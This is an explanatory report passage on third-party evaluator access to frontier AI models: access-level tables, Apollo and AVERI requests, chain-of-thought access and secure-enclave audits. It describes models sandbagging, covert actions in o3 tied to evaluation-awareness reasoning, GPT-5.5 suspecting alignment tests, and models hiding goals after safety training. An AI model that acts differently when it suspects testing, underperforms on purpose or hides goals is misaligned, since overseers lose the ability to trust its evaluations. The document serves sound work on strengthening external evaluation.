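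| | AL1 | Added at AL2 | Added at AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, versions from different stages of training, a version without refusal training, chain of thought, switching safety filters on and off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, changes to how the software picks tokens, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with a custom measure of error, full access to the filters |
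| Information | Topics in the training data, system prompt, the model's tools, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | Tool and sampling settings, detailed methods of internal tests | Detailed contents of the training data, design of the agent software, full internal reports, safety datasets |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

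The Code recognizes three standards for what is appropriate: best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3, respectively. They expect the levels to change as companies' practices do.

AL2 access can make a test much more precise without making the model any easier to understand. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of answering a dangerous multiple-choice question correctly. An evaluator with AL1 access who asks it 1,000 times has about a 37% chance of never seeing the right answer. With AL2 access, she can read the answer's log-probability, about −6.9, from a single run and calculate the 0.1%, but she still doesn't know why the model prefers other answers.

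Charnock and colleagues think companies could clearly offer AL2 today. They also report that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on closed models, and that the evaluators who tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. An evaluation that short wouldn't meet even AL1, however much of the model the evaluators could see.

Representation reading is hard to place on this scale. It needs the activations of only one layer, which is gray-box access under the taxonomy's definitions. But the list for AL2, the gray-box level, does not include activations. They first appear at AL3, as "full access", and the discussion of white-box access includes detecting "lying" and "honesty" inside a model as an example. Under these lists, an evaluator would need AL3 to get an honesty score, even though she would not need the gradients or custom fine-tuning that come with it.

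*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) adopted the three levels after workshops that the British defense think tank RUSI held with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, but it changed what they include. It puts "selected activations" in AL2, which allows representation reading one level lower. It also moves the raw chain of thought up from AL1 to AL2, and its white-box level explicitly includes the weights, which Charnock and colleagues don't list for AL3. So if a company says that it gave evaluators AL2 access, readers need to know which definition it is using.

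A company that used the stricter list could refuse to share activations by arguing that AL3 is experimental. That would be a poor reason to withhold the scores from one layer, because Charnock and colleagues say that companies don't have to provide the same level of access in every respect.

### What Apollo Research and AVERI ask for

In May 2026, Apollo Research published a policy position with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which works on independent audits of AI companies. They argue that models now recognize tests so often that evaluators need "deeper, white-box access" to judge whether people could lose control of a model. The table compares their main requests with the two versions of the access levels.

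| Request | Does the evaluator work with activations? | Level in Charnock and colleagues | Level in Hurel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw chain of thought | No | AL1 | AL2 |
| Fine-tuning | No | AL2 | AL2 |
| Versions with fewer safeguards | No | AL1 | Not listed separately |
| Intermediate activations | Yes | AL3, though some count as gray-box | AL2 for some, AL3 for all |
| Steerable endpoints | The service changes them, but she needn't see them | AL3, as a way to change internal states | AL3, as a way to change internal states |

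A steerable endpoint lets an outsider query a model while the company's software adds or removes a steering vector. The evaluator might only have a switch labeled "less aware of tests". She could compare the model's answers with the switch on and off, as Anthropic did with its own models. She could do this without seeing any numbers from inside the model.

Three of the five requests therefore involve no activations. A company could grant only those three and announce that it had met most of Apollo's requests for white-box access, even though its evaluators still couldn't look inside the model. Readers who associate "white-box" with activations would wrongly assume that the evaluators could examine them.

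Apollo separately argues for access to activations because it expects them to be harder than text to disguise through training. Safety training might stop a model from expressing a bad goal without removing the goal, and the model might stop writing down its suspicions of a test. Apollo's expectation is plausible, but activations can still be hard to interpret, as shown by the probes that failed on new kinds of lie despite having full access to them.

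Apollo's position on when evaluators should get activations is a bit unclear. At one point it asks for them by default wherever someone can reasonably suspect sandbagging or evaluation awareness, but its final recommendations include them in the minimum access for everyone. In practice the two requests are equivalent, because Apollo also tells evaluators to assume that evaluation awareness is always present.

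Its most useful proposal may be "access parity". Outside evaluators should get access equivalent to what the company's own evaluators relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it. Applying this rule wouldn't require agreement on what "white-box" means. But a company that never looked at its model's activations would not have to give outsiders access to them, and might even have a reason not to start looking.

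Apollo's best evidence for deeper access is the o3 experiment, a joint project with OpenAI that did not use the model's activations. Covert actions became more common when researchers removed the model's written thoughts about being evaluated, and less common when they inserted such thoughts.

The two edits moved the rate of covert actions in opposite directions, by 11 and 5.9 percentage points. This is what one would expect if the thoughts themselves mattered, and it is harder to explain as the general disruption that any clumsy edit might cause. The experiment is therefore better evidence of why o3 behaved as it did than a count of how often a model suspects a test. The explanation is still partial, because the experiment doesn't show how o3 came to suspect a test or how the suspicion changed its next action.

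The experiment doesn't fit neatly under either label. The researchers changed only text, so they didn't use the model's internals, but they needed more access than ordinary customers have. Charnock and colleagues let evaluators view the reasoning at AL1 but don't mention editing it.

### The chain of thought as output and as privileged access

The chain of thought is technically an output, but companies often hide it from customers. The glossary entry in *Frontier AI Auditing* covers both text that an evaluator gets by prompting and text captured through "internal model traces". Anyone can ask a chatbot to explain its steps, but an evaluator who wants a hidden trace needs the company to release it.

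People who call the chain of thought black-box are usually thinking of how the model produces the text, while those who call it gray-box are thinking of who can read it. The European Code lists chains of thought alongside activations and gradients without classifying any of them as black-, gray- or white-box.

A test of GPT-5.5 shows how much the difference can matter. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes how Apollo checked whether the model would deliberately do badly on a test. To give it a motive, Apollo suggested that a high score might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. GPT-5.5 still scored 100% on both versions of one set of questions and 99.6% on another task. An evaluator who saw only the answers would probably have concluded that the model doesn't hide its abilities.

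Apollo could also read GPT-5.5's reasoning traces. The traces showed moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected its alignment was being tested in 52% of the samples where it had a reason to do badly, compared with 0% of the comparison samples. This makes the nearly perfect scores less reassuring, though it doesn't prove that the model would have behaved differently without the suspicion.

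OpenAI says that Apollo and another independent evaluator, METR, have used such traces in evaluations of its models since GPT-5. Under Charnock and colleagues' definitions, Apollo's test was black-box, and the same test would also be black-box if the evaluator saw only the answers. If a report gave only this label, readers would not learn whether the evaluator saw the traces, which is the most important difference between the two tests. Calling Apollo's test "white-box" would also mislead readers, by suggesting that Apollo had looked at activations.

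Even the phrase "with access to the chain of thought" can be too vague, because it could mean access to the raw text or to a summary, which Hurel and colleagues distinguish. If the raw text contained the sentence "This may be a test, but I'll answer normally", the summary might read "The model considered the question and answered it." An evaluator who found no suspicion in a thousand such summaries would have learned very little about whether the model suspected it was being tested.

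### How to run analyses without seeing the weights

Companies have reasons to limit access besides avoiding criticism. Hurel and colleagues, whose project Google supported, list seven kinds of risk, including theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities, tampering, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation should have ended. Giving access to an honest evaluator can still be risky because someone could break into her computer.

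Even gray-box access can reveal trade secrets. A language model usually computes its scores *z* by multiplying the last layer's activations *h* by a table of weights *W*:

z = Wh

If *h* contains *d* numbers, every list of scores is a weighted sum of the same *d* columns of *W*, however large the vocabulary is. If *d* = 2, for example, an evaluator with two different lists can normally build any other list by combining them. An evaluator can find *d*, which companies often keep secret, by collecting many lists and counting how many are independent. Log-probabilities allow much the same calculation, because they differ from the scores only by a constant within each list.

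Evaluators also need to keep their test questions private. If a company sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, which would make the next model's score less meaningful. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluations have to protect the privacy of both sides and that current methods do this poorly, especially for evaluators.

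Several recent designs try to let an evaluator test a company's model inside a secure enclave, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory so that not even the computer's owner can read it. The chip contains a secret key from the factory, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the software running inside the enclave. The company and the evaluator each check that this fingerprint matches the one they expect. If it does, the company sends in the model's weights and the evaluator sends in the test. The enclave runs the agreed software, releases the results and shuts down. Both parties still have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

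*Attestable Audits* (2025) describes an early prototype that ran safety benchmarks in enclaves at about 2.2 times the cost of using an ordinary processor. The results would be published in a public registry so that users could check that the model they're using is the one auditors tested.

In 2026, Google let outsiders test one of its closed models this way. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing et al., 2026) reports that AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with private questions about subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and that AVERI's staff then judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

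Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) write in their blog post about the pilot, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". According to the paper, however, some of Google's code was too difficult to open for inspection, outsiders can't fully reproduce parts of the software, and Google's own services sign and verify the enclave's report. AVERI accepted the arrangement knowing that it couldn't inspect all of the code. The pilot was still an improvement on sending the questions through Google's ordinary service, but evaluators had to trust Google more than the blog post suggests.

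The Gemini test used only inputs and outputs. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) describes a test that went further, in which Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, ran an interpretability tool inside enclaves supplied by Tinfoil, McCann-Sayles and Verma's company. Pour Demain's proposed system would let an evaluator record activations, steer the model and compute gradients with respect to its inputs without seeing the weights.

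For GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, the enclave made this kind of analysis about 33% slower. The tool itself causes a much larger slowdown. Models normally run fast by replaying a recorded sequence of operations, and the tool has to turn this off to copy out the activations. In another set of measurements, a job that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the tool and 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long, with both the tool and the enclave. McCann-Sayles and Verma think engineers could reduce the slowdown by turning off the replay only for the layers an evaluator wants to read.

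Some parts of a secure system for deep outside evaluation don't exist yet. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* (2026) proposes a standard interface for reading a model's internals and a checkpoint that limits what leaves the secure enclave. According to the paper, the enclaves are ready for use, but the interface is only a design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure systems that are possible and those already implemented.

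### Is an analysis in an enclave white-box?

Representation reading suits an enclave well. Suppose an evaluator wants honesty scores for 10,000 answers from a layer with 8,000 activations, reading one token per answer. Exporting the activations would release 80 million numbers. If the enclave computes the scores, it needs to release only 10,000.

The checkpoint would still need rules about which directions she can use. If she chose (1, 0, 0, …) as her "honesty" direction, each score would be the first activation. With 8,000 such directions, one for each activation, she could read out the whole layer. A company could limit the number of directions or require her to show how she found them.

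Whether this is white-box in the access sense depends on how much the company lets her run. If she can run any analysis but can't copy the weights, she has what the 2024 audit paper calls "de facto white-box" access. If the company approves only honesty scores from one layer, gray-box is the better description. McCann-Sayles and Verma call the tests in Pour Demain's project "gray box evaluations" and the access those tests need "limited white box access". The Gemini pilot was black-box, even though the weights and the test were in the same enclave.

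Pour Demain's test clearly uses the model's internals, and the Gemini pilot doesn't. An enclave is also better than having a company run a probe and email the scores to the evaluator. If the evaluator can check the software and identify the weights, she doesn't have to take the company's word for how it got the scores.

None of this makes an evaluation white-box in the understanding sense. The signed fingerprint shows which program ran, but evaluators still have to work out what its results mean. An enclave may even make the model harder to understand, because researchers who trace a model's computation usually choose each experiment after seeing the last one, and in Trask and colleagues' design both sides have to approve the code before it runs. That works for a fixed set of questions but could be very slow for research that takes hundreds of small steps.

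Evaluators who work inside the company might avoid some of these delays. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes this arrangement, either on site or with the access of a remote employee. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding independent evaluators with "employee-like" privileges, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026). That term doesn't specify whether evaluators can read a model's activations, since an interpretability researcher probably has that access and an accountant at the same company probably doesn't.
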